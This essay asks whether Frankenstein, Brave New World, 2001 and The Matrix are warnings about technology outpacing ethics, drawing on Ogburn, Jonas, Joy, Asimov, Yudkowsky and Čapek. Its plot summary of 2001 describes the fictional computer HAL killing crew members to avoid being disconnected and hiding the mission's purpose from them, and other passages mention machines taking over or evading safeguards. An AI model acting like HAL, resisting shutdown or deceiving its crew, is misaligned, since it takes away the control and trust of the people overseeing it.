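# Frankenstein, Brave New World, 2001 and The Matrix as warnings about technology outpacing ethics

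## The four stories and the claim made about them

Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein, or The Modern Prometheus* (1818) and Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932) are novels. *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), which Stanley Kubrick directed and wrote with Arthur C. Clarke, and *The Matrix* (1999), by Lana and Lilly Wachowski, are films. People who worry about technology often cite all four as warnings, usually that technical power grows faster than the understanding, rules or will needed to use it well. A short name for this claim is moral lag.

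The four stories have less in common than the list suggests. *Frankenstein* is about a single artificial man made of flesh. *Brave New World* is about a society of people who are grown in bottles, drugged and mostly contented, and it has no thinking machines. Only the two films, *2001* and *The Matrix*, concern artificial minds of the kind engineers now try to build.

### The plots

Victor Frankenstein, a student from Geneva, discovers at the University of Ingolstadt how to give life to dead matter. He spends nearly two years building a man about eight feet tall. When the creature opens his eyes, Victor runs from the room in disgust. The creature wanders off, learns to speak and read by watching a family from a hovel beside their cottage, and finds that almost everyone who sees him attacks him or flees. He kills Victor's young brother and lets a servant die for the crime. Then he asks Victor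 for a female companion. Victor agrees and begins the work, but he imagines the pair having children and destroys her unfinished. In revenge the creature kills Victor's closest friend and later his bride. Victor pursues him to the Arctic, where he tells his story to the explorer Robert Walton as a lesson in "how dangerous is the acquirement of knowledge" and dies aboard Walton's ship. The Marymount University editors of the 1818 text find Victor's hubris at fault in that version, and fate or chance at fault in Shelley's 1831 revision.

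Huxley set Brave New World in London, some six centuries after his own time. The World State grows its citizens in bottles, fixes their caste before birth, teaches them in their sleep to like their place, and gives them a drug, soma, for any remaining unhappiness. Its motto is "Community, Identity, Stability". John, the son of a World State woman, grew up reading Shakespeare on a reservation in New Mexico and comes to London as an outsider. After his mother dies, he throws away a hospital's soma ration and starts a riot, and the police bring him before Mustapha Mond, the Controller for Western Europe, who has also read Shakespeare. Mond explains that after a terrible war people were ready to give up high art, religion and free scientific research for stability, and he defends that choice. John claims the right to be unhappy. He goes to live alone in an old lighthouse, where sightseers pursue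 him, and he hangs himself.

*2001* opens among starving man-apes. Soon after a black slab appears, one of them learns to use a bone as a club and kills a rival with it. Millions of years later, people dig up a second slab on the Moon, which sends a signal towards Jupiter. The ship *Discovery* follows the signal. Two astronauts, David Bowman and Frank Poole, are awake, three more are in hibernation, and a talking computer, HAL 9000, runs the ship's systems. HAL predicts a fault in an antenna unit. The men can find nothing wrong with it and agree in private to disconnect HAL if the prediction proves false, but HAL reads their lips. It kills Poole, cuts off life support to the sleepers, and refuses to let Bowman back into the ship. Bowman forces his way in and shuts down HAL's higher functions while HAL tells him that it is afraid. A recorded briefing then reveals the purpose of the mission,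 which HAL had known and kept secret from the two men. The film doesn't explain why HAL killed, but Clarke's novel of the same year does.

In *The Matrix*, a programmer known as Neo learns from a rebel, Morpheus, that his city is a simulation. People built thinking machines early in the twenty-first century, and a war followed. Morpheus does not know which side struck first, but he knows that people blackened the sky to cut the machines off from sunlight. The machines won and now farm humans, as Cave and Dihal put it in *The automaton chronicles* (2018). Human bodies lie in pods and supply power while their minds live, unaware, in a shared simulation of 1999. Agent Smith, a program that polices the simulation, tells Morpheus that the first version had no suffering and that human minds would not accept it. Cypher, another rebel, betrays his friends in exchange for a comfortable life back inside,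 with no memory of having left. He knows the steak he is eating is unreal, and he prefers it. Neo dies, revives with power over the simulation, and promises to show everyone else what it is.

### Three claims under one name

Moral lag sounds like a single claim. It is at least three, and people slide from one to another without noticing.

In the first version of the claim, a technology is available before anyone has worked out what is right. Suppose a widow can already buy a program, built from her dead husband's old messages, that writes to her in his manner. Thoughtful people disagree about whether this is a harmless comfort or uses him in a way he might have hated, and about whether it matters that he never agreed. Older customs about letters and graves give them only a little guidance.

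In the second version, people know well enough what is right, but laws and institutions lag behind. Almost everyone agreed that drivers should not text at the wheel, for example, but legislatures still took years to ban it specifically.

The third is barely a lag. People know what is right and have the means to do it, but those with the power to decide choose otherwise. For example, a firm might let customers subscribe with one click but make them phone during office hours to cancel. Its managers know this is unfair and keep doing it because it is profitable.

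These versions need different remedies, so it matters to distinguish them. Slowing a technology down gives people time to think and draft laws, which could help the widow and could have helped on the roads. It doesn't help with the subscription, which needs a regulator with the power to fine or a competitor who makes leaving easy. Someone who mistakes the third version for the first will ask for more ethical reflection where there is already plenty, without changing the position of the people who profit.

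Mond shows how easily this can happen with a story. LitCharts' *Brave New World*, a study guide, highlights his remark that he may break the laws because he makes them, which is how he has read books he forbids to everyone else. Another guide, American Literature's *Brave New World*, describes him as the one man who fully understands the bargain behind the World State. Mond knows the alternatives, so his ignorance of them can't be the cause of whatever has gone wrong in his London. Victor Frankenstein looks more like a case of the first version. Before starting work, he debates whether he has the skill to make a man or should attempt a simpler animal, but he gives little thought to what he would owe either. Even there, a critic can answer that he knew well what a parent owes a child.

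### The same idea outside fiction

The American sociologist William Ogburn gave the idea its best-known scholarly form in his 1922 book *Social Change*, where he called it cultural lag. He distinguished a society's material culture, which is its houses, factories, machines and goods, from its adaptive culture, which is everything people use to adjust to those things, including customs, beliefs, laws and governments. When material culture changes, adaptive culture tends to change later, and the time between is a period of maladjustment.

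Ogburn wanted to measure the delay as well as name it. He set out to show that a custom had suited the old conditions and that a replacement would suit the new ones better, then to date the change in conditions and the change in custom. His first example was American forests. Clearing land made sense while settlers were few and trees seemed endless. After the Civil War the population grew, railways spread, and loggers stripped the Great Lakes region, but the country had no serious conservation policy until about 1904. Ogburn thought one should have begun roughly a generation earlier, a lag of a quarter of a century or more.

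Ogburn's more detailed example was injury at work. He used an estimate that industrial accidents killed about 28,000 people in the United States in 1917 and disabled some 875,000 for four weeks or longer. Under the older liability laws, an injured worker generally had to sue his employer or settle. A commission in Illinois found that only 53 per cent of those who received compensation had it within two years, and legal expenses took between a tenth and a half of what courts awarded. The newer compensation laws paid according to the injury, almost automatically. Ogburn thought these laws had faults, including payments that were too low, but they suited a world of dangerous machines far better than lawsuits did. A 1924 review of his book, also titled *Social Change*, gives further examples of delayed reform. Compulsory schooling, juvenile courts and child labour laws all came after the move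 from farm to factory had upset family life.

A weakness of Ogburn's method is that historians can date a law's arrival but must judge when it should have arrived. To say that conservation was due in the 1870s, Ogburn had to judge that the waste was bad and that somebody could reasonably have acted on it at the time. He conceded that both ends of the interval were hard to place. A lag of twenty-five years is therefore only partly a measurement, and a reader who rejects Ogburn's judgment will find no lag.

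His forests also contain all three versions of moral lag. At first few people saw a problem. Then some did, but government was slow to act. By 1922 forestry was a well-developed science, at least in principle, but many private owners kept cutting in the old way. Calling the whole episode a lag hides the fact that these owners were more unwilling than late.

Ogburn allowed for exceptions to cultural lag and did not claim it was a law of nature. He thought a society might prepare its rules before the machines came, though this would take a great deal of planning and foresight, and that art or education could change while technology did not. He was also cautious about a gloomier idea that often accompanies his own, that people are cave dwellers trying to live in a modern city and that their inherited nature cannot keep up. He accepted that human biology had probably changed little since the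 ice age, but this did not mean that modern life suits people badly. Very little is known about how the cave dwellers felt, and a culture can adjust to human nature even if human nature does not change. Office workers who no longer hunt, for example, can exercise in a gymnasium. Cultural lag is therefore a claim about institutions that people can alter, and it does not by itself support the view that technology has permanently outrun human nature.

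David Collingridge, of the Technology Policy Unit at the University of Aston in England, described a different problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A technology is easy to change early on, when its effects are hard to foresee. By the time the effects are clear, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. In 1900, for example, a city could have kept cars out of its centre at almost no expense, but it had little reason to. Seventy years later, jams, fumes and road deaths were good reasons to do so, but families had bought houses miles from work on the assumption that they would drive. Ogburn had already noticed how hard the effects are to foresee. He wrote that hunters who take up the gun may kill off the animals they live on, and the full social results of an invention seemed to him impossible to foresee.

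Collingridge's dilemma is easy to confuse with moral lag, but it can arise even when ethics isn't slow. Perfectly moral lawmakers who could pass laws overnight would still face it, because they wouldn't know the consequences of a technology at the start. The first version of moral lag, in which nobody yet knows what is right, therefore has two possible causes. More philosophy helps if nobody has thought hard enough about the question, but not if the answer depends on effects that haven't happened yet.

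Legal writers call the second version the pacing problem. Technology changes continually, while law changes in occasional steps. Legislatures meet in sessions, and a statute that defines a product by its current features may describe an obsolete product by the time courts apply it. Some of this slowness is deliberate, because the hearings, votes and appeals that delay good rules also stop bad ones. A complaint about the pacing problem therefore needs some reason to think that the faster rule would have been right.

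### Two questions about the stories

Ogburn used accident figures and dates of legislation as evidence, while Shelley, Huxley, Kubrick and the Wachowskis told stories. Readers disagree about what a story can add to that kind of evidence.

Sarah Dillon, who helped to lead a research programme on stories about AI, says in the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL* that science fiction offers "a vast body of thought experiments" and that people should treat it as an important dataset. The first description is easier to defend than the second. Stories can raise possibilities that nobody had considered, but a dataset is supposed to show how often things happen, and authors do not pick their machines at random. Dillon's colleague Kanta Dihal makes the point in the same article about Isaac Asimov, whose fictional robots must obey a short list of built-in laws: "If Asimov's Laws worked perfectly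 there would be no story!" Kubrick likewise needed HAL to fail for the plot of *2001*, but audiences would have learned just as much about computers if HAL had run the ship to Jupiter without incident.

The other question is whether the stories change what people do. Dillon believes that fiction has influenced science as much as the reverse, and her colleague Beth Singler says that stories about AI directly influence the researchers who build it. Dillon also asks whose stories will shape AI systems themselves, since these learn from what people have written. The article supports these claims about cause and effect with anecdotes. The best is Dihal's example of a 100-page US Navy report that mentions Asimov's laws. This is good evidence that someone writing for the Navy knew the stories, but it doesn't show that they changed what the Navy did.

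## The case for heeding the stories as warnings

The case for heeding the four stories starts from the idea that people can build things whose effects they cannot picture, and take little care over what they cannot picture. Novelists picture things for a living, so they may have something to offer engineers, even if Shelley and Huxley could not see the future. The German-born philosophers Günther Anders and Hans Jonas worked out versions of this argument.

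### Anders and the limits of imagination

Anders was writing in 1956, when the United States and the Soviet Union had both recently tested hydrogen bombs. In a passage quoted by Dawsey (2026), he complained that people could make such bombs but could not imagine what they would do. People's feelings fell short too, since a bomber crew could kill hundreds of thousands but nobody could mourn that many. Anders called the distance between making and imagining the Promethean gap, after the Titan who stole fire for mankind. According to Political Theology Network's *Technological Totalitarianism*, he thought the gap also weakened people's sense of responsibility for what they did through machines. *Fear of AI is nothing new* quotes a 1962 line in which he called his contemporaries "inverted Utopians", because they made things they could not imagine, while ordinary utopians imagine things they cannot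 make.

Part of Anders's puzzle was that people grasp the horror of one murder but freeze at a hundred thousand deaths and fall back on cold calculation, according to Compact's *Gunther Anders the Philosopher at the End of the World*. He corresponded for years with Claude Eatherly, who had piloted a support aircraft for the bombing of Hiroshima.

This is a different complaint from cultural lag. Eatherly's generation already had rules against killing, and faster legislation would not have helped anyone feel what the bomb did, though a vivid story might have. But Anders's own example also counts against stories, because novelists mostly write about a few people. Shelley makes readers feel the deaths of Victor's brother, friend and bride, but on Anders's account they could already feel one or two deaths, and they still cannot feel a hundred thousand. A defender can answer that a minister or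 an engineer needs only enough grief to stop and ask what the machine will do. That seems right, though it is less than Anders wanted.

### Jonas's heuristic of fear

Jonas left Germany in 1933 and later taught in New York. His book *The Imperative of Responsibility* came out in German in 1979 and in English in 1984, and Ferguson (2025), in *Toward a “strong” normativity of fear in Hans Jonas and Aristotle*, notes its influence on the German Green Party. Jonas argued there for what he called a heuristic of fear. A heuristic in this sense is an aid to discovery. The argument goes roughly like this:

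1. Human power now reaches across the planet and far into the future, while earlier ethics dealt with acts whose effects were close at hand.
2. People today therefore have a duty not to gamble with the existence or the essential character of humanity.
3. Knowing about a duty moves nobody without some feeling behind it, and feelings hardly respond to strangers who are not yet born.
4. People recognise a bad thing more easily than a good one, and disagree about it less.
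5. So they ought to imagine bad outcomes on purpose, let themselves feel afraid, and give a bad forecast priority over a good one.

*The Heuristics of Fear* (Franzini Tibaldeo, 2015) quotes Jonas's claim that moral philosophy must "consult our fears prior to our wishes". *Brave New World* illustrates how this could work. Suppose a reader has always said that happiness is all that matters, but she recoils from Huxley's city, where nearly everyone is happy. She has learned, without anyone having to build the city, that she values something else, perhaps truth or freedom.

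Jonas had already claimed in *Technology and Responsibility* (1972) that recent technology put ethics on a new footing. This is hard to deny for nuclear weapons, since no earlier generation could have killed everyone. But Ferguson reports that Jonas was more afraid of the slow exhaustion and pollution of the planet by ordinary industrial life. That danger is less of a break with the past than nuclear war, since it is closer to what Ogburn's loggers did to the Great Lakes forests, though on a much larger scale.

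The duty in the second premise is harder to apply to humanity's essence than to its existence. Few people would defend gambling with humanity's existence, but Claremont Review of Books' *Technology Philosophy and Faith* quotes Jonas as also forbidding gambles with the "essence" of man, and people disagree about what that is. The World State is in no danger of dying out, so anyone who invokes Jonas against it must say which part of being human its citizens have lost and why they should want it back.

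Ferguson doubts the claim that only feeling can move people, which he thinks is armchair psychology. An engineer may design a dam for a once-in-a-thousand-years flood because the building code requires it, without ever fearing for the people downstream. Ferguson does find support for the other half of the premise in the philosopher Sabine Roeser, who says that imagined cases generally move people less than cases they can see. This explains why future generations get so little attention. It is also a problem for anyone who proposes novels as the cure, because novels present imagined cases too.

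Jonas's claim that people agree more readily about what is bad holds well for plague but less well for the futures in these stories. The computer designer Danny Hillis once said that he would take a silicon body if it let him live to 200, a prospect that other people find horrifying.

A duty to be afraid is also odd, since people can't summon emotions at will. Drawing on Aristotle, Ferguson answers that the duty covers acts of imagination, over which people have some control. A driver who once nearly crashed at a junction can recall the near miss whenever she approaches it, and drive more carefully. Choosing to read a disturbing novel would be a similar act. Ferguson still thinks Jonas left too much open. Jonas did not say whether children should feel this fear, or how much of it anyone should feel, and fear can paralyse people as well as rouse them.

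Jonas did grant that what people fear most is not always what most deserves fear, and he called fear a useful "first word" in ethics that could not also be the last. On this reading, a frightening story gives people a reason to investigate, but they need other evidence before they ban anything.

### Huxley marks his own forecast

When Huxley wrote *Brave New World* in 1931, he expected its World State to arrive long after his grandchildren's time. By *Brave New World Revisited* (Huxley, 1958), he thought it was close. He considered his version of the future likelier than the rule by terror in George Orwell's *1984*, provided the great powers avoided nuclear war. He based this on behavioural research, which found that punishment suppresses an act for a while, but reward changes what people do for longer and with fewer side effects. He thought the Soviet Union was already moving this way, because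 it paid its engineers and scientists well and mostly left them alone if they kept out of politics.

Huxley conceded that babies would not be grown in bottles for a long time, so governments would have to shape people after birth. This is a large concession, since the bottles are what most readers remember. The rest of his forecast, rule by reward and manipulation, is loose enough to fit a great many societies, including some he would have been happy to live in.

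Huxley also made two predictions that can be checked. He expected the world's population, then about 2.8 billion, to double in less than half a century, and it did so in about forty years. He also expected crowding to cause scarcity and scarcity to cause unrest, which governments would respond to by taking more power. He wrote that it was "a pretty safe bet" that within twenty years every overpopulated and underdeveloped country would be under totalitarian rule, probably Communist. This political prediction, which was the one his warning was about, was wrong. By 1978 many poor countries did have dictators, but India, the most populous country after China, had voted its government out of office the year before.

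### Joy and the case for giving up research

Bill Joy was a co-founder and the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, a computer company, so he was hard to dismiss as an enemy of machines. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) wrote about genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology, the building of devices at the scale of molecules. He feared that the products of all three might copy themselves, as an engineered germ can when it spreads, which would make them harder to contain than a bomb that goes off once. Nuclear weapons had also required rare materials and protected information, whereas he thought a small group with the right knowledge might be able to misuse the new technologies. Companies were developing these technologies for profit, which gave them little reason to publicise the dangers.

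Joy considered other people's proposed ways to avoid the danger. Settling space would leave most of humanity behind, and a defensive shield of tiny machines might malfunction and attack living things. He concluded that the only realistic choice was relinquishment, which meant limiting the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. His models were the unilateral American decision to give up biological weapons and the 1972 and 1993 treaties on biological and chemical weapons, which he thought embodied the same choice. He admitted that checking compliance would be harder this time. Inspectors would have to examine ordinary companies, which would lose some privacy and protection for trade secrets, and scientists would have to risk their own careers to report colleagues.

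The precedent is weaker than Joy made it look. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty and secretly kept a very large biological weapons programme. *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, a reply from May 2000, called Joy's thoughts about relinquishment unrealistic and accused him of ignoring people who had studied these dangers before him. He also thought that molecular assemblers, machines able to build almost anything molecule by molecule, were quite likely within twenty years, but nobody has made one. He estimated that an intelligent robot might be possible by 2030, which is still a few years away.

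Joy's own experience also bears on whether stories work as warnings. Almost twenty years earlier he had read Frank Herbert's novel *The White Plague*, in which a molecular biologist releases a disease in revenge for the murder of his family. He also knew the Borg, the part-machine conquerors in *Star Trek*, and he asked himself why such stories had not worried him before. He became worried only in 1998, when Ray Kurzweil, an inventor he respected, argued during a conversation in a hotel bar that thinking robots were a near-term possibility.

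This is one man's recollection, but it suggests that a vivid story has little effect until someone credible says it could happen. After that, Joy found a use for the story Herbert had written years earlier. To name his main fear about genetic engineering, he wrote that it gave people the power to create "a White Plague".

### What a story can do that a risk report cannot

A risk report typically lists hazards, with estimates of how likely and how severe each one is. If the University of Ingolstadt had asked for one on Victor's experiment, a careful assessor might have listed escape and injury to the public, but probably not the creature's loneliness, which leads to the killings. Shelley finds this hazard by following the consequences of one choice, Victor's flight from the room. Each consequence depends on how people behaved earlier, which is hard to show in a table of separate hazards.

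Shelley also lets the creature tell several chapters of the story himself. Whoever commissions a risk report usually decides whose losses to include, and can easily leave out those of the experiment's own subject. A novelist can put that subject's account at the center of the book. Readers of Frankenstein may still side with Victor, but they will have heard the creature's account first.

The last advantage of these stories is that they raise ethical questions early. Collingridge's dilemma was that a technology is easiest to change before anyone knows its effects. Shelley's readers could argue about what people would owe a being they created when nobody was close to creating one, no company had invested in the technology and no voter's job depended on it.

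Readers could not learn from Mary Shelley what would really happen, because she made up the plot. Treating it as an observation would mean relying on fictional evidence. Huxley, explaining the brevity of his 1958 book, warned that omission and simplification can help people "to understand the wrong thing". He was writing about essays, but a story leaves out even more. The plot of *2001*, for example, has no regulator or rival manufacturer. The film can still lead a viewer to ask whether a crew should be able to switch off the machine that keeps them alive.

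### Remembering the hits

Admirers of these stories often say that they came true. Sceptics answer that people remember the stories that came true and forget the rest, which would make writers look prescient even if they were only guessing. Suppose 200 stories each make one definite prediction, and each prediction has a 5 per cent chance of coming true within fifty years by luck alone. On average, ten will succeed. If the predictions are independent, the chance that all of them fail is 0.95 to the power of 200, which is less than one in 25,000. Even if each prediction has only a 1 per cent chance, two will succeed on average, and there is about an 87 per cent chance of at least one success.

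Real stories each contain many vague predictions, so chance produces more matches than this. Writers also borrow from one another. If fifty of the 200 stories contain a rebellious robot because their authors had all read the same earlier story, their agreement is better evidence of what they read than of how robots will behave.

A fair test would fix the list of stories before anyone looked at the results, score only specific predictions, and count the failures. If 40 of 200 predictions came true where chance would give ten, the writers would deserve credit for knowing something. Nobody can run this test on four stories chosen for their fame, especially when they may be famous because they seemed to come true.

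The best reply is that a warning is not a forecast, so a story can raise a question worth asking even if its plot never happens. Shelley could be right about what makers owe to the beings they make even if nobody ever animates a corpse. This seems right, but anyone who defends the stories this way can no longer cite the predictions that came true as proof.

### Warnings that work, and warnings that forbid too much

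A warning can also prove false because people heeded it. A summary of Jonas's essay *The Heuristics of Fear* describes his hope of being a Cassandra in reverse. In Greek legend, Cassandra foretold disasters correctly, but nobody believed her. Jonas wanted people to believe him and act, so that his prophecies would not come true.

This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks a disaster that never came was never a danger. But it also lets people who make predictions count every failed one as a success. Evidence from the time can distinguish a warning that was heeded from one that was wrong. If an inspector warns that a bridge is about to fall, and engineers repair it, the bridge stands and the warning looks false, but the engineers have photographs of the cracked steel. Someone who credits a novel with preventing a disaster needs similar evidence, such as a record of who changed course because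 of it, or a place where nobody did and the harm followed. Huxley's prediction about poor countries doesn't meet this standard, because Indian voters had their own reasons for voting out their government.

The most serious difficulty is with giving bad forecasts priority, because a person with enough imagination can attach a catastrophe to almost anything. Under this rule, we should stop genetic engineering because it might produce a plague. But we should also continue it, because a natural plague might arrive that only genetic engineering could cure. Joy himself thought golden rice, a crop engineered to contain vitamin A, was probably a good thing if its developers took proper care. He reached that view by weighing a likely benefit against the dangers, rather than by heeding the worst case.

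Jonas can reply that he reserved his absolute prohibition for gambles with humanity as a whole. This excludes most everyday cases but leaves open how small a chance still counts as a gamble. Joy recounts that before the first atomic test in 1945, the physicists worried that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. A revised calculation put the chance at three in a million. With about 2.3 billion people alive, the expected toll was about 7,000 deaths, before counting the later generations whom Jonas wanted to protect. If three in a million is too high, Jonas's rule provides no threshold for deciding whether three in a billion would be acceptable.

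The physicists had at least begun as Jonas asked, by imagining the worst outcome and taking it seriously enough to calculate whether it could happen. Edward Teller, whose figures had raised the alarm, said he was later able to rule it out entirely. A reader frightened by *Frankenstein* or *2001* can ask for the same kind of check, but will need to find someone who can do the calculation.

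## The case that the stories tell us about people, not machines

Many critics think that nobody can check a fear of HAL or of Victor's creature against the behaviour of machines, because the fear was never really about machines. The physicists of 1945, by contrast, could calculate whether the air would burn because their fear was about how nitrogen behaves. The critics argue first that writers give artificial minds whatever traits a plot needs, whether or not a real machine would have them. They also argue that the invented machines stand for people, such as workers, slaves or tyrants. The two arguments are connected, since a writer who needs a machine with human motives has to borrow them from some human being.

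### What a plot needs

In 2017 and 2018 the Royal Society and a Cambridge research centre held four workshops on how people portray AI, attended by more than 150 researchers, journalists, artists, officials and business people. The Society's report, *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018), gives three reasons why fictional AI in the English-speaking West usually looks human. People think of themselves as the most intelligent animals, so they model other intelligent beings on themselves. Writers imagine machines doing human jobs, so they picture a metal version of the servant or translator the machine replaces. Film and television also need bodies on the screen, and hiring an actor is the simplest way to get one.

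Stories also need conflict, because a perfect world is dull to read about. Studios narrow the choice further by preferring to fund films that resemble earlier ones. Lana Wachowski, who co-directed *The Matrix*, complained that "the system abhors originality". Much real AI also has no face. The Royal Society's *The stories we all tell about technology* (2017) mentions systems that help doctors detect breast cancer and help emergency services respond to floods, and neither would be easy to portray as a villain.

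If this account is right, fictional artificial minds should tend to be humanlike, single and hostile. Victor's creature is all three by the end of the novel. HAL barely has a body, but it speaks in a calm human voice, takes pride in its record and becomes afraid when Bowman disconnects it. The machines of *The Matrix* are a civilisation, and the ones outside the simulation look more like squid than people. But the Wachowskis gave them a humanlike spokesman, Agent Smith, who wears a suit, loses his temper and tells Morpheus that he can't stand the smell of the simulation. His human traits make him a good villain, but they aren't evidence about real software.

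A determined writer can resist the pressures of plot and money. In E. M. Forster's story *The Machine Stops*, people depend on a machine that is all around them, and worship it, until it breaks down. Iain M. Banks wrote a series of novels about a society that benevolent artificial minds run rather well. An idea's presence in a story therefore doesn't show that the writer included it to serve the plot.

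In *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019), Cave and Dihal surveyed 300 works of fiction and nonfiction and sorted what they found into four hopes, each with a matching fear.

| Hope | Matching fear |
|---|---|
| Immortality: much longer lives | Inhumanity: losing one's identity |
| Ease: a life free of work | Obsolescence: becoming redundant |
| Gratification: machines that fulfil one's desires | Alienation: people no longer needing each other |
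| Dominance: power over others | Uprising: the machines turn on their makers |

Cave and Dihal think control links the hope and the fear in each pair. A general with an obedient robot army hopes for dominance, but if the army stops obeying, he faces an uprising. An analysis presented at the Royal Society's workshops, drawing on more than 100,000 film subtitles, also found that control and its loss recur in films about AI.

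All eight entries in the table concern things people wanted or dreaded long before computers, like death, work, company and power. This partly supports the critics. But people care about any technology because it might help or harm them. A survey of hopes and fears about antibiotics would also mention death, and antibiotics do prevent deaths. The classification shows where the emotion in these stories comes from, but whether a given fear is justified depends on the machine.

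### Asimov and the Frankenstein complex

Isaac Asimov, a biochemistry professor and novelist, had grown tired of the uprising plot decades earlier. He called the attitude behind it the Frankenstein complex, which he defined as "the unreasoning human fear of robots". From 1939 he wrote stories meant to combat it, with robots as servants and friends. Their three built-in laws roughly require a robot to protect people, obey them and preserve itself, in that order of priority.

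An Aberystwyth University essay on Asimov's views reproduces his argument that designers put thought into making every artefact safe. Knives have hilts, stairs have banisters and pressure cookers have safety valves. He asked readers to consider a robot as another artefact, no more an insult to God than the others.

It is a sensible argument against the idea that making a robot is sacrilege, but a weaker argument that robots will be safe. A knife's hilt protects only the person holding it. A safety valve works because steam behaves the same way every time, whereas a machine that can plan might look for a way around its safeguards. The word "unreasoning" also assumes part of what he needed to show. Some people fear robots without any reason, but calling the fear a complex doesn't answer those who give reasons.

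### Generalising from fictional evidence

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI who has long argued that advanced systems could destroy humanity, had a different complaint about film robots, that people draw conclusions about the world from events invented to entertain them. He named this mistake in a 2003 talk, according to *Generalization From Fictional Evidence* (Nesov, Ravid and steven0461). In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (Yudkowsky, 2007), he wrote that when he brought up advanced AI, the first response more than half the time was a mention of *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov.

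Part of his case is that films are selected for being entertaining, not for being likely. He quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who asked when anyone last saw a film in which humanity suddenly dies out and nobody replaces it. Bostrom thought this might be much more likely than a war in which human heroes beat the robots, but that it wouldn't be much fun to watch.

Correcting for that bias would not be enough, because a story also has to be definite. A forecaster can say "I don't know" or assign probabilities to several outcomes, but a novelist has to choose one, down to the color of a character's earrings. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a parody in which a spaceman carries a titanium sword with 30 per cent probability and an iron crowbar with 20 per cent.

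He measures the evidence needed to support all this detail in bits, where one bit is enough to double the odds on a claim. Suppose that the future shown in *The Matrix*, with its people in capsules, is one possibility among 2 to the power of 100, which is about a million million million million million. It would take 98 bits of evidence to raise the odds to one to four, and ten more to make them 256 to one in favour. Almost all the evidence is therefore needed to establish that a possibility deserves attention, and a person who starts by asking whether *The Matrix* will come true has skipped that step. The 100 is only an illustration, since nobody knows how many bits the film's future would require, but the point doesn't depend on the exact number.

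Yudkowsky argues that people treat the *Terminator* films as a historical case, as though building a very smart AI had already led to nuclear war on a planet similar to Earth. He doesn't claim that they mistake the films for prophecy. Nobody hid in a shelter on 29 August 1997, the date of the nuclear war in the films. He once caught himself treating fiction as history too. When somebody cited a character in a Vernor Vinge novel as evidence about brain implants, Yudkowsky protested that the character had lost most of his hardware, and then realised that the character had never existed.

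In that case, he thought it would have been fair to say that Vinge chose to write the character that way, for reasons that may or may not have included an honest forecast. By the same standard, HAL is slight evidence of what Clarke, who knew a good deal about science, thought possible in 1968, but it doesn't count as an example of a computer that killed its crew.

### Robots as workers

The best evidence for the second argument, that the machines stand for people, is the play that introduced the word "robot". Karel Čapek's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* opened in Prague in January 1921. His brother Josef coined the word, according to the Linda Hall Library's *Scientist of the Day*. It comes from *robota*, which Jordan's *The Czech Play That Gave Us the Word 'Robot'* describes as the forced labour of serfs.

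An island factory makes Čapek's Robots from flesh, not metal, mixing it in vats and spinning their nerves in a mill. Domin, the general manager, asks a visitor, Helena, what sort of worker is best in practical terms. She guesses an honest and hard-working one, but he says it is the cheapest. The engineer who designed the Robots therefore left out whatever did not help them work, including happiness and the wish to play the piano. A Robot costs 150 dollars, clothes included, and three-quarters of a cent an hour to run, and it replaces two and a half workmen. The company's physiologist, Gall, is developing nerves that will let Robots feel pain, so that they stop damaging themselves in the machinery. Nobody plans to give them souls, which the business manager, Busman, says would increase the cost of production.

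When Alquist, the builder, objects that every worker in the world will be unemployed, Domin agrees. He promises that within ten years goods will be almost free, poverty will end, and people will live only to perfect themselves.

Ten years later the Robots, which governments have trained as soldiers, surround the factory. Inside, the managers argue about who is to blame. Gall confesses that he secretly changed the character of a few hundred Robots, and Helena, now Domin's wife, says he did it because she asked him to make them more human. Busman calculates that this is only about one Robot in a million and dismisses it. He blames the number of Robots, and says customers' demand, not the management, was responsible for it. Alquist blames the shareholders and says that "their dividends are the ruin of mankind". Busman then goes out to buy the Robots off with half a billion in banknotes and cheques,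 and dies on the electrified fence. The Robots kill everyone except Alquist, whom they spare because he is a worker.

*R.U.R.* has so much about prices in it that it is plainly about labour. Čapek made a similar point in a 1935 newspaper column, published in English as *The Author of the Robots Defends Himself* (1996). He had learned, to his horror, that a Moscow studio had made a film about mechanical robots trampling the world. He refused responsibility for the idea that machines could replace people, or that love or rebellion could awaken in cogwheels. He wrote that his Robots were a protest against "the mechanical superstition of our times", and admitted that he had lost because the world wanted metal robots.

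Čapek's own interpretation doesn't settle what the play means, though, and his earlier comments are harder to fit to a purely social reading. After the premiere he told a London magazine, as quoted by Jordan, "The product of the human brain has escaped the control of human hands." The two views are compatible, since people can lose control of a technology that has no will of its own. English readers have also had to judge from an incomplete play. In *The Phenomenology of Robots*, Kinyon (1999) points out that the translation American audiences first knew cut a Robot called Damon, whom she considers central to the play's philosophical themes.

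### Tyrants, employers and colonists

Isabella Hermann, a political scientist who studies science fiction, extends the argument from workers to rulers. In *AI, science (fiction) and the need for a human-centric approach in academia* (2024), she reads Skynet, the computer that starts the war in *The Terminator*, and the ruling machines of *The Matrix* as images of any system so oppressive that nobody can oppose it. She thinks their appeal comes partly from fear of uncontrolled technology and partly from a much older fear of tyranny.

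Her best example is *Brave New World*. The 2020 television adaptation replaced the World State's human rulers with an AI called Indra. She also suspects that a new film of Franz Kafka's *The Trial* would turn the court that persecutes his bank clerk into an inscrutable AI. If a computer can replace the people in charge while the oppression stays the same, the story is probably not about the computer.

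Yet replacing Mustapha Mond with Indra may lead viewers to blame a technology that ran ahead of ethics, rather than a ruler who knew what he was doing. A machine used as a metaphor for unaccountable power can therefore help draw attention away from the people who hold that power.

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang thinks something similar happens outside fiction. In a 2021 interview, excerpted in *Ted Chiang: Fears of Technology Are Fears of Capitalism*, he said that "most fears about A.I. are best understood as fears about capitalism". In a passage highlighted in Downes's post of the same name, he added that technology isn't fundamentally about putting people out of work, and that people lose their jobs because companies under capitalism lay them off to cut costs.

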